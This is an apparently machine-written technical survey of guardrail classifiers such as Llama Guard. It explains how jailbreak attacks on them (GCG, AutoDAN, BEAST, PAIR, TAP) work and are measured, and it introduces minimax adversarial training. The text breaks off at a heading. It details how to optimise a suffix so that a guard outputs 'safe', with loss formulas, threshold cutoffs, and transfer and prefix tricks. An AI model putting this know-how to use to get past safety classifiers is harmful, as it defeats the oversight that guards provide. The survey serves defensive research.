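# Jailbreak resilience of guardrail models: minimax training against optimised adversarial suffixes

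## What guardrail models do and how attacks on them are measured

A guardrail model, or guard, is a classifier that runs separately from the language model it protects. It labels user inputs or model responses as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software blocks any text labelled unsafe. Developers add guards because a language model's own training to refuse harmful requests is imperfect. A jailbreak is an input written to make the system give harmful help it should refuse, and a guard may catch one that the language model fails to refuse.

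Guards can themselves be attacked. Many are language models, and an attacker can run an automated search for an adversarial suffix, a string of text that, when placed after a harmful request, changes the protected model's behaviour or the guard's verdict. The best-known search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to choose which parts of the suffix to replace. Minimax defences run this kind of search during their own training or optimisation. The defender repeatedly looks for the most damaging attack and adjusts the defence to withstand it, aiming to minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause. Published success rates measure quite different things, so it is hard to judge how well this approach works without knowing what each rate measures.

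### From a conversation to a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, has a typical design. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for evaluation. The guard's input has four parts: guidelines that describe each category of forbidden content, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The output begins with a single token (a word or piece of a word), either "safe" or "unsafe". If the token is "unsafe", a list of the violated categories follows. Since the guidelines are part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

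A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it might write next. To get a probability out of a guard, one takes the logits of the two verdict tokens and ignores the rest. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula, which for two labels is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

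The guard flags the text when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ that the operator sets. At $\tau = 0.5$, the guard picks the token with the larger logit. At $\tau = 0.2$, it flags a text even if the "safe" logit is ahead, as long as the lead is no more than about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). An attacker who wants to fool the guard therefore aims to push the difference between the two logits past the cutoff set by $\tau$.

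A guard's confidence scores can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets and found that two open guards, Llama Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful items caught.

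When a model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, an operator has little room to tune its threshold. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier, Iris, built for reviewing logged conversations, with models that read a policy and write out a verdict. On user requests, Iris and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had similar F1 scores at default settings, 88.8% and 88.5%. When the team set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, a large difference that the F1 scores did not show. The ranking deserves some caution because the benchmark and the policy both come from the company that built Iris. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

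Training labels partly determine what a guardrail model classifies as harmful. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave annotators a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous conversations. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard twice, labelling those conversations unsafe to train a "defensive" guard and safe to train a "permissive" one. On public benchmarks, the defensive guard misses 16.2% of harmful prompts on average and the permissive one 29.4%, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The *AEGIS* annotators agreed only about 74% of the time, so any detection rate also reflects a fair amount of human disagreement about what counts as harmful.

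### Input guards, output guards and the whole system

An input guard checks the user's message before the protected model answers. An output guard checks the answer, usually together with the request. If it waits for the complete text, a user watching the answer appear will already have read it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that runs again after every finished sentence and stops the answer once the score reaches the threshold. For guards that work token by token, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts a response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, so a single stray score does not cut an answer off.

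Output guards may be more reliable than input guards under attack. Liu and colleagues found that jailbreaks worsen guards' calibration more on prompts than on responses, and they suspect this is because the attack distorts the prompt more than the answer. But an output guard may still rely on the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a test on 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which one response turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The base guard flagged only the harmful response in just 13.9% of pairs. It never flagged only the safe one, an error that a guard judging the responses would sometimes make. It was probably basing its verdicts on the prompt, which the two responses shared. A prompt that causes an input guard to miss an attack could therefore cause this kind of output guard to miss it too.

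An attack can target the guard alone, the protected model alone, or the whole system. An attack on the guard succeeds when the guard labels a harmful text "safe", and an attack on the protected model succeeds when the model complies. An attack on the whole system succeeds only when the same text does both. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak guardrails, reports how often prompts pass the guard and how often they both pass the guard and draw a harmful answer from the protected model. For the second figure, GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success.

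It is tempting to multiply the two failure rates. If 10% of attacks pass the guard and 10% break the model, surely 1% do both? That holds only if the failures are independent. The correct product is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{guard passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{guard passes})$$

and the second factor can be much larger than the model's overall failure rate. The *SoK* benchmark includes 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Without a guard, 7.8% of them succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard, placed in front of the model, let 56.3% through. Independence would predict about 44 successes against the combination, and the benchmark recorded 62. So the prompts that worked on the model were also, disproportionately, the ones that got past the guard. With a different guard, the intention-checking version of SelfDefend, the simple product predicts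 22 successes and the benchmark recorded 22. Independence sometimes holds, then, but one has to measure the whole system to find out.

Those prompts were fixed in advance. An attacker who optimises a single text against both components searches for cases where they fail together, which makes the simple product even less reliable. The product can also overestimate the attack's success, because wording that gets past the guard may stop the jailbreak from working.

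### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would move the score.
- With score access the attacker can submit any input and gets back the model's scores, but not its weights.
- With output-only access the attacker gets the final result and nothing else. For a guard, that is the bare verdict.

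Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, so its attackers have white-box access. OpenAI's moderation service returns a probability for each category of harm, which puts it at the second level. A chat product that simply declines to answer gives output-only access, and its users may not learn whether the guard or the protected model refused.

Attacks can still succeed when a model withholds its scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a method for image classifiers that uses only the final decision and finds alterations about as small as those found by gradient-based methods. Text is harder to search because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually. But an attacker who sees only verdicts can also develop an attack on a different model and then use it on the target. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) lists such transfer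 attacks as one of the main label-only approaches.

In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises a text on one model and then tries it on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the text to defeat a particular defence. The categories overlap, because someone who suspects that a product runs a modified Llama Guard can optimise against the public version and transfer the result. Nasr and colleagues complain that most tests of defences don't include adaptive attacks.

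Readers can therefore tell little about how hard a test was from the name of the algorithm. For the GCG results in *SoK*, the benchmark's creators optimised suffixes against the protected model and then showed them to the guards, which makes it a transfer test for the guards. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG directly against the classifiers they studied, separately for each item, so only their results measure what an attacker with gradients can do to a classifier.

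### Detection rates and success rates

*RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measures guards by the harmful content detection rate (HDR), the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags. On 100 harmful requests, Llama Guard's HDR was 84% with no attack. It fell to 79%, 70% and 78% with three appended GCG strings, all optimised on chat models, and to 65% with AutoDAN, another transferred attack.

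The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted items on which an attack achieves its goal. It is tempting to read it off as 100% minus the HDR, which would give 30% for the second GCG string. But Llama Guard had already missed 16 of the 100 requests with no attack at all. Howe and colleagues count only items that the classifier got right beforehand, since a mistake on any other item could reflect a lack of capability as easily as a lack of robustness. For a guard this becomes

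$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged before the attack and missed after it}}{\text{harmful items flagged before the attack}}$$

For the second string, the denominator is 84. The numerator is at least 14, the net fall from 84 to 70, which gives an ASR of at least 17%. The ASR could be as high as 36%, because the string may also have caused the guard to catch some requests it had missed before, and each of those would offset one successful attack in the net figure. Attack strings can increase the number of requests flagged. With its threshold at 0.2, Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier, flagged 38% of the same requests without an attack and 72% with one of the GCG strings attached. Calculating the exact ASR therefore requires the verdicts for each request.

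The correction matters most for guards that already miss a lot of harmful content without an attack. *ExpGuard* reports that Llama Guard, with no attack, misses an average of 40.5% of harmful prompts and 58.2% of harmful responses on public benchmarks. Counting these misses as successful attacks would make almost any suffix look effective.

Neither HDR nor ASR penalises overblocking, so a guard that flagged everything would have an HDR of 100% and an ASR of zero. The false positive rate, the share of benign items that a guard flags, measures overblocking.

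### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard detects 95% of harmful prompts and has a false positive rate of 1%. The guard blocks 95 harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones, so slightly more than half of the prompts it blocks are benign, even though both rates sound excellent.

Now suppose every harmful prompt carries an adversarial suffix, which cuts detection to 70%. The operator responds by lowering the threshold. The effect depends on the guard, but suppose it brings detection back up to 90% and raises the false positive rate to 5%.

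| Situation | Harmful flagged | Harmful missed | Benign flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| Attack, same threshold | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| Attack, lower threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |

The attack makes the guard miss six times as many harmful prompts. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.96% to 98.71%, because most prompts are benign. The lower threshold catches 20 more harmful prompts but blocks 396 more benign ones, or about 20 for each harmful prompt caught. If only a quarter of the harmful prompts carried the suffix, the guard would catch about 89 of the 100 at the original threshold, so lowering it would block just as many extra benign prompts but catch far fewer extra harmful ones.

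Real guards may offer a worse trade-off than this. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, Llama Guard gave a harmful request with an adversarial suffix an unsafe probability of only 0.073, so even a threshold of 0.2 would have let it through. They also lowered the thresholds of two commercial moderation services from 0.5 to 0.2, a setting they call impractical for real use. Perspective API's HDR without an attack rose from 2% to 38%, but it still detected none of the AutoDAN prompts. The HDR of OpenAI's service never exceeded 12%. The test contained only harmful requests, so the effect on false positives is unknown. An adaptive attacker can also keep optimising until the score drops below the new threshold.

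### Security, cost and utility

The *SoK* benchmark scores guardrails on security, efficiency and utility, and a guard that does best on one can do badly on another. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, produced the lowest average attack success rate for the whole system when screening inputs, 13.5% compared with 23.7% without a guard. It also added the most noticeable delay. Llama Guard, also screening inputs, added almost no delay but only reduced the rate to 22.7%.

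However, reasoning does not always make a guard more accurate. Na's two-billion-parameter guard, which gives a verdict in a single pass, scored slightly higher than a three-billion-parameter reasoning guard on harmful responses (F1 of 77.3% against 76.6%) and took about 1/150 of the time. The reasoning guard scored higher on harmful prompts (78.7% against 75.9%). An operator might reasonably use a slow guard on inputs, where it runs once, and a fast one on outputs, where it runs repeatedly as the answer streams.

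A guard's measured utility depends heavily on the benign texts used to test it. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false positive rates of 0.01 to 0.02% on benign answers for the best of its probes, which are small classifiers attached to the answering model. At 0.02%, the service in the worked example would block 2 benign items, compared with 99 for the guard with a 1% false positive rate. But ordinary benign text is easy to classify. *SoK* uses both everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and OR-Bench prompts that look toxic but are harmless. A guard can have almost no false positives on everyday instructions and still block a pharmacist's question about lethal doses.

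## The attacks used to test guardrails

Tests of how well guards resist optimised suffixes usually start from GCG. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to make chat models comply with harmful requests. The attack needs only a loss with a gradient, so testers can also use it against a classifier. Other attacks search over whole sentences, or use a second language model or people to do the search.

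### How GCG chooses a suffix

GCG leaves the request unchanged and alters only a fixed number of tokens after it, 20 in the original experiments. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of that length. That is too many to try, so the algorithm starts from a placeholder suffix and changes one token at a time.

Let $x$ be the whole input, including the suffix, and let $y_1, \dots, y_H$ be the tokens that the attacker wants the model to produce next. The loss is the negative log-probability of that target:

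$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the target. Each step of the search then has four parts:

1. **Gradient.** The algorithm treats each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the vector at each position $i$. The estimated effect of replacing the current token $x_i$ with another token $v$ is

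$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g_i[v] - g_i[x_i]$$

2. **Shortlist.** For each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the ones with the largest predicted fall in loss.
3. **Exact re-scoring.** It creates 512 candidate suffixes. Each one changes a single randomly chosen position to a random token from that position's shortlist. The model then runs on every candidate to get its true loss.
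4. **Greedy update.** The candidate with the lowest true loss becomes the new suffix.

GCG has to re-score the candidates because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Suppose the current loss is 2.0 and the gradient predicts losses of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 for three replacements, but their true losses are 2.3, 1.6 and 1.9. GCG would adopt the second replacement, which lowers the loss to 1.6, instead of the first, which has the lowest predicted loss but raises the true loss to 2.3.

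The original experiments ran GCG for 500 steps, so each attack evaluated 256,000 candidates. This is a small part of the search space, since a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token changes alone. At each step, GCG shortlists 5,120 of these changes and tries about a tenth of them. It therefore finds a good suffix, but that suffix is not guaranteed to be close to the worst one for the defender.

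Most of GCG's components already existed. AutoPrompt, an algorithm from 2020, also uses gradients to shortlist replacements, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG considers every position. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce 57% of the exact harmful strings they targeted, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt, with the same number of candidates per step.

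### Agreement or a "safe" verdict

For a chat model, the target is an opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer, but a model can comply in many different words, and an answer written for one request won't suit another. A single word of agreement is too loose a target, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject. The opening phrase is a compromise that relies on the model going on to give the answer it has agreed to give.

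A model that starts by agreeing to a harmful request doesn't always go on to comply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) put attacks in which the model agrees and then refuses in a separate category. A low loss on a chat model is evidence of a jailbreak, but someone still has to read the answer to confirm it.

For a guard that begins its output with a verdict, the target can be the single token "safe". With the two-label probability from the previous section, the loss becomes

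$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}} = -\log p_{\text{safe}} = \log\left(1 + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

The loss directly measures what the attacker wants. The guard passes the text once the loss falls below $-\log(1-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the operator's threshold. The cutoff is about 0.69 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 0.22 at $\tau = 0.2$. Lowering the threshold makes the attacker search for longer, but it doesn't change the direction of the search. A guard that writes out its reasoning first is a less convenient target, because its verdict depends on text it hasn't generated yet.

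Suffixes transferred from a chat model, like the GCG strings in Yuan and colleagues' test, are easier for a guard to catch than suffixes optimised against the guard itself, because the loss used to find the transferred suffixes does not include the guard's verdict. Conversely, a suffix optimised only for a "safe" verdict may not affect the protected model.

### Searching for more readable text

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so defenders can detect them by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model. Random strings have higher perplexity than ordinary prose. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average perplexity of 1,532 for GCG prompts optimised on the open chat model Vicuna-7B, compared with 23 for a handwritten jailbreak. A perplexity filter with its threshold set from ordinary unattacked requests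 cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

AutoDAN, the attack the paper introduces, is a genetic algorithm that avoids this filter. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak, which a language model rewrites in many ways to create a population of prompts. The algorithm scores each prompt by the probability that the target model gives an agreeing reply, the same loss GCG uses. It keeps the best prompts unchanged, swaps sentences among the others, and replaces some of their words with near-synonyms that have appeared in high-scoring prompts. The attack needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

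The resulting prompts had a perplexity of 46 on Vicuna, and the filter didn't reduce their success at all. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request on one A100 GPU, against 15 for GCG, so readability cost nothing extra in computation. Some of its strength comes from its starting point, however. The handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna, though on only 2% to Llama-2, where AutoDAN reached 61%. (A different algorithm from 2023, which uses gradients and penalises high perplexity, is also called AutoDAN.)

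*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, an attack designed for speed. BEAST builds a suffix from left to right by beam search and, unlike GCG, never changes an earlier token. It keeps $k$ partial suffixes at a time. At each step it samples $k$ possible next tokens for each of them from the target model's predictions, computes the loss of all $k^2$ extensions and keeps the best $k$. Sampling from the model's predictions tends to make the text more readable than GCG's.

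With $k = 15$ and a suffix of 40 tokens, BEAST scores about 8,800 candidates, roughly 3% of GCG's total. It succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-7B in 2.65 minutes each, and on 66% in ten seconds with a much narrower beam. A larger $k$ also makes the text less readable. A perplexity filter reduced BEAST's success rate within one minute from 89% to 70%, so its text only partly evades such filters. BEAST succeeded on only 9% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in one minute and 12% in two.

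### Language models and people as attackers

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only the target's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model as the attacker. The attacker rewrites the harmful request, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and tries again. The standard setting runs 30 conversations with at most three attempts each, or 90 queries at most.

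PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten queries per success, and on 48% of requests to GPT-4. PAIR's 90 queries and GCG's 256,000 count different operations. Each PAIR query produces a reply of up to 150 tokens and also requires running the attacker and judge models, while a GCG query is one pass through the model to score a candidate. Comparing the counts is therefore a good guide to how often an attacker must contact someone else's service, but a much poorer guide to total computation.

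*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that are off the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The process stops at a jailbreak or after ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

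On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Removing branching lowered its success rate to 48%, even with 40 fresh starts. Removing the check that prunes off-topic prompts lowered it less, to 72%, but raised the average number of queries to 55.4.

The same output guard can look useful or nearly useless depending on which search is used to test it. In an early test, Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard behind each target model and replaced any answer it flagged with a refusal. On GPT-4o, TAP's success rate was 94% without the guard and 96% with it, but the average number of queries rose from 16 to 50. On GPT-4 Turbo, the guard reduced PAIR's success rate from 44% to 22%.

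In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and it learns only from the conversation. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model. In the version Nasr and colleagues used in 2025, a language model proposes attack texts, receives a score for each and updates its weights with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces the proposals scoring above the average of their group. A judge can supply the score by reading the target's reply, so the attack does not need gradients from the target. A guard's verdict alone is less useful as a score, because an attacker that always fails gets the same score for every attempt.

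Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Simple gradient algorithms find attacks on image classifiers far more reliably than any person, but human attackers remain important for language models. Automated attacks on these models are slow, need a lot of tuning, and have routinely done worse than expert humans. This is a problem for minimax training, where an algorithm has to stand in for the strongest attacker.

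### Why the same attack gets different success rates

When testers optimise a separate GCG suffix for each request, published success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat vary widely. Zou and colleagues report 56%, the AutoDAN experiments 45%, and Chao and colleagues 2%, although the algorithm and model are nominally the same. The AutoDAN experiments left out Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it to behave safely. Chao and colleagues included the default system prompt, and they also used different requests and a stricter judge.

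The choice of judge can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% and Llama Guard on 76%. Llama Guard wrongly labelled only 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, but it missed 47% of the real ones. Chao and colleagues chose it because they wanted few false alarms, but its misses mean that their success rates are probably too low. A rule that looks for refusal phrases wrongly labelled 23% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. Sadasivan and colleagues used a rule of this type for BEAST, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of five replies contained no refusal.

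Some high success rates don't measure the strength of the attack, because the model complies with most harmful requests anyway. BEAST scores 99 or 100% on Guanaco-7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-7B, but those models complied with 93 to 99% of the harmful requests without an attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none, which makes it a much better test. PAIR and TAP each had a success rate of only 4% against it in their own papers, so querying the model did not make up for lacking access to its weights.

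### Universal suffixes and transfer

An attacker who must run a new search for each request pays the full cost every time. A universal suffix works on many requests, including ones that played no part in the search. To find one, GCG adds up the losses over a set of requests $r$ and, if desired, several models $m$, and looks for a single suffix $s$ that minimises the total:

$$\min_{s} \sum_{m} \sum_{r} \mathcal{L}_m(r \oplus s)$$

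Here $\oplus$ means that the suffix follows the request. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 requests from AdvBench, the benchmark of harmful requests that they published with GCG. It worked on 88% of those 25 requests and on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 56% when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. The shared suffix may have done better partly because each step over 25 requests uses more computation. Optimising for many requests at once may also make the search less likely to fit the quirks of a single request.

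A universal suffix is a serious problem for a guard because only one attacker has to do the work of finding it, and everyone else can copy it. However, a copied string is easy to block once the defender has seen it.

Transfer to other models is less dependable. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried it on commercial ones. It worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% to GPT-4, but only 1.8% to Claude 2. When a request counted as broken if any of four suffixes worked, these figures rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which might explain why the GPT models were more vulnerable. The experiments also showed signs of overfitting. Late in the search, the loss on the source models was still falling slowly while success on other models declined, so a suffix's loss on one model is a poor guide to its effect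 on another.

Later tests found much less transfer from GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues took 50 GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna and got 4 successes on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Of 49 TAP prompts from the same source, 7 worked on GPT-4 and 20 on GPT-4o. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that providers may have updated their models against GCG, or that text without natural meaning tends to transfer poorly. The AutoDAN results favour the second explanation. Prompts optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna with AutoDAN and 14% with GCG, and no provider had patched Vicuna in between. But AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompt already worked on 34% of requests, so the search doesn't explain all of that difference.

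### How a suffix captures the model's attention

Suffixes optimised for one request vary widely in how well they work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues generated 1,200 of them on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest on 20 to 60%.

The researchers propose an explanation involving attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software wraps each message in fixed template tokens, and the last of these come between the user's text and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these final template tokens, nearly every successful jailbreak failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. When they copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones,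 most of the failed attacks succeeded.

To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, they split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into the parts $Y_i$ contributed by each earlier token. The dominance of the suffix $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in S} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The contribution of the harmful instruction almost vanished in the upper layers. More universal suffixes tended to dominate more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the correlation was strongest. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

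As a countermeasure, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens. On a set of GCG prompts, this cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by no more than about two percentage points. The suffixes had been optimised against the unmodified models, so an adaptive attacker might do better. All these experiments used chat models. A guard built on a language model also produces its verdict right after its template tokens, so a suffix could plausibly drown out the request there in the same way, but that would need to be tested separately.

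### Moving the tokens to the front

The attention account may be specific to suffixes. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five chat models of about seven billion parameters and placed the optimised tokens either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better. On Qwen2.5, prefixes succeeded on 60% of 100 requests and suffixes on 45%, while on Mistral, prefixes succeeded on 71% and suffixes on 94%.

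They then tried each optimised string in both positions and counted a success if either worked. This raised the success rate for prefixes on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. The rise was far larger for some transferred attacks, with suffixes optimised on Llama-2 going from 24% to 73% on Vicuna. Two attempts always do at least as well as one, so a fair comparison would also give the original position a second attempt. Still, a rise of 49 points is unlikely to be luck, and a tester who checks only the end of the prompt would miss attacks that work only at the start.

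Eddoubi and colleagues found that during successful prefix attacks, the request received more attention than the adversarial tokens in most layers. They measured attention from the words of the reply, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the template tokens, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a defence that looks for a dominant block of text at the end of the input could easily miss a prefix.

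### How the families compare

GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP date from 2023 and BEAST from February 2024. They were first tested on chat models that are now old, so the success rates from those tests are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current systems. The methods are still in use. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, from May 2026, builds on TAP, and defenders have used GCG's search to write protective text.

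In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences using gradient-based attacks and methods that work directly on text. They called the gradient-based attacks still unreliable and recommended the text methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote GCG-style algorithms that outperformed 33 earlier ones on the same computing budget, which weakens that judgement for guards with public weights. Testing a guard against the original GCG therefore means using an attack that is several years old and no longer the strongest of its kind.

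| Family | What it searches over | Access needed | Readable text? | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single-token changes to a fixed-length suffix | White-box | No | 256,000 candidates per request |
| BEAST | Suffixes built one token at a time | Scores | Partly | About one GPU minute per request |
| AutoDAN | Words and sentences of a handwritten prompt | Scores | Yes | About 12 minutes per request on one A100 GPU |
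| PAIR | Rewritten requests, in parallel conversations | Output only | Yes | At most 90 queries per request |
| TAP | A branching tree of rewritten requests | Output only | Yes | 12 to 116 queries on average, depending on the target |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights of an attacker model | Output plus a score from a judge | Usually | Training a model, with many queries |
| Human red-teaming | Anything a person can think of | Output only | Usually | People's time; over 500 participants in the 2025 competition |

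## The minimax objective and what it promises

A classifier normally learns by minimising its average loss on labelled examples. Let $\theta$ stand for its weights, $(x, y)$ for a text and its correct label drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ for the loss. Training then looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial suffixes almost never occur in ordinary traffic, so they barely affect a guard's average loss on that traffic. This loss can be near zero even if the guard misclassifies most harmful prompts once an attacker has chosen a suffix for each.

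Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the objective for image classifiers. They let an attacker alter each image before the classifier sees it, and minimised the loss after the most damaging alteration. With suffixes in place of altered pixels, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x \oplus s, y)\Big]$$

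Here $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of suffixes the attacker may add to $x$, for example every sequence of 20 tokens. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker, who knows the weights, picks a separate suffix for each prompt. If the maximum were outside, the attacker would have to use one universal suffix for every prompt, which cannot do more damage on average than suffixes chosen for each prompt.

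A guard could achieve a low loss on harmful prompts by flagging everything, so the objective also needs benign examples. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) train chat models on a weighted sum of the loss on attacked harmful prompts and the loss on normal instructions. For a guard, the simplest equivalent is to include benign prompts in the objective without adversarial suffixes.

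A low enough value of the minimax objective would rule out every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Suppose the loss on a harmful prompt is $-\log p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and the guard's threshold is 0.5. The guard misses a prompt only if this loss exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over harmful prompts, then suffixes in $\mathcal{S}$ can defeat the guard on at most about 10% of those prompts, because each such prompt has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69. This bound holds only if the worst-case loss is the true maximum, and it covers only suffixes in $\mathcal{S}$ and prompts that resemble $\mathcal{D}$.

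### Alternating attack and update

Adversarial training approximates the minimax objective by repeating two steps. In the inner attack, the defender holds the weights fixed and searches for a way to alter each example in a batch so that the loss rises. In the outer update, the defender adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those same altered examples. The new weights have new weak points, so the next round starts with a new attack.

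Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner attack. PGD moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, repeats this several times, and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps per image.

Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the inner attack used in training. A network trained against a one-step attack classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but 0% under seven-step PGD, so high accuracy against a weak training attack can accompany no robustness to a stronger one. The same architecture trained against seven-step PGD was partially robust, scoring 50.0% under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

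### Danskin's theorem

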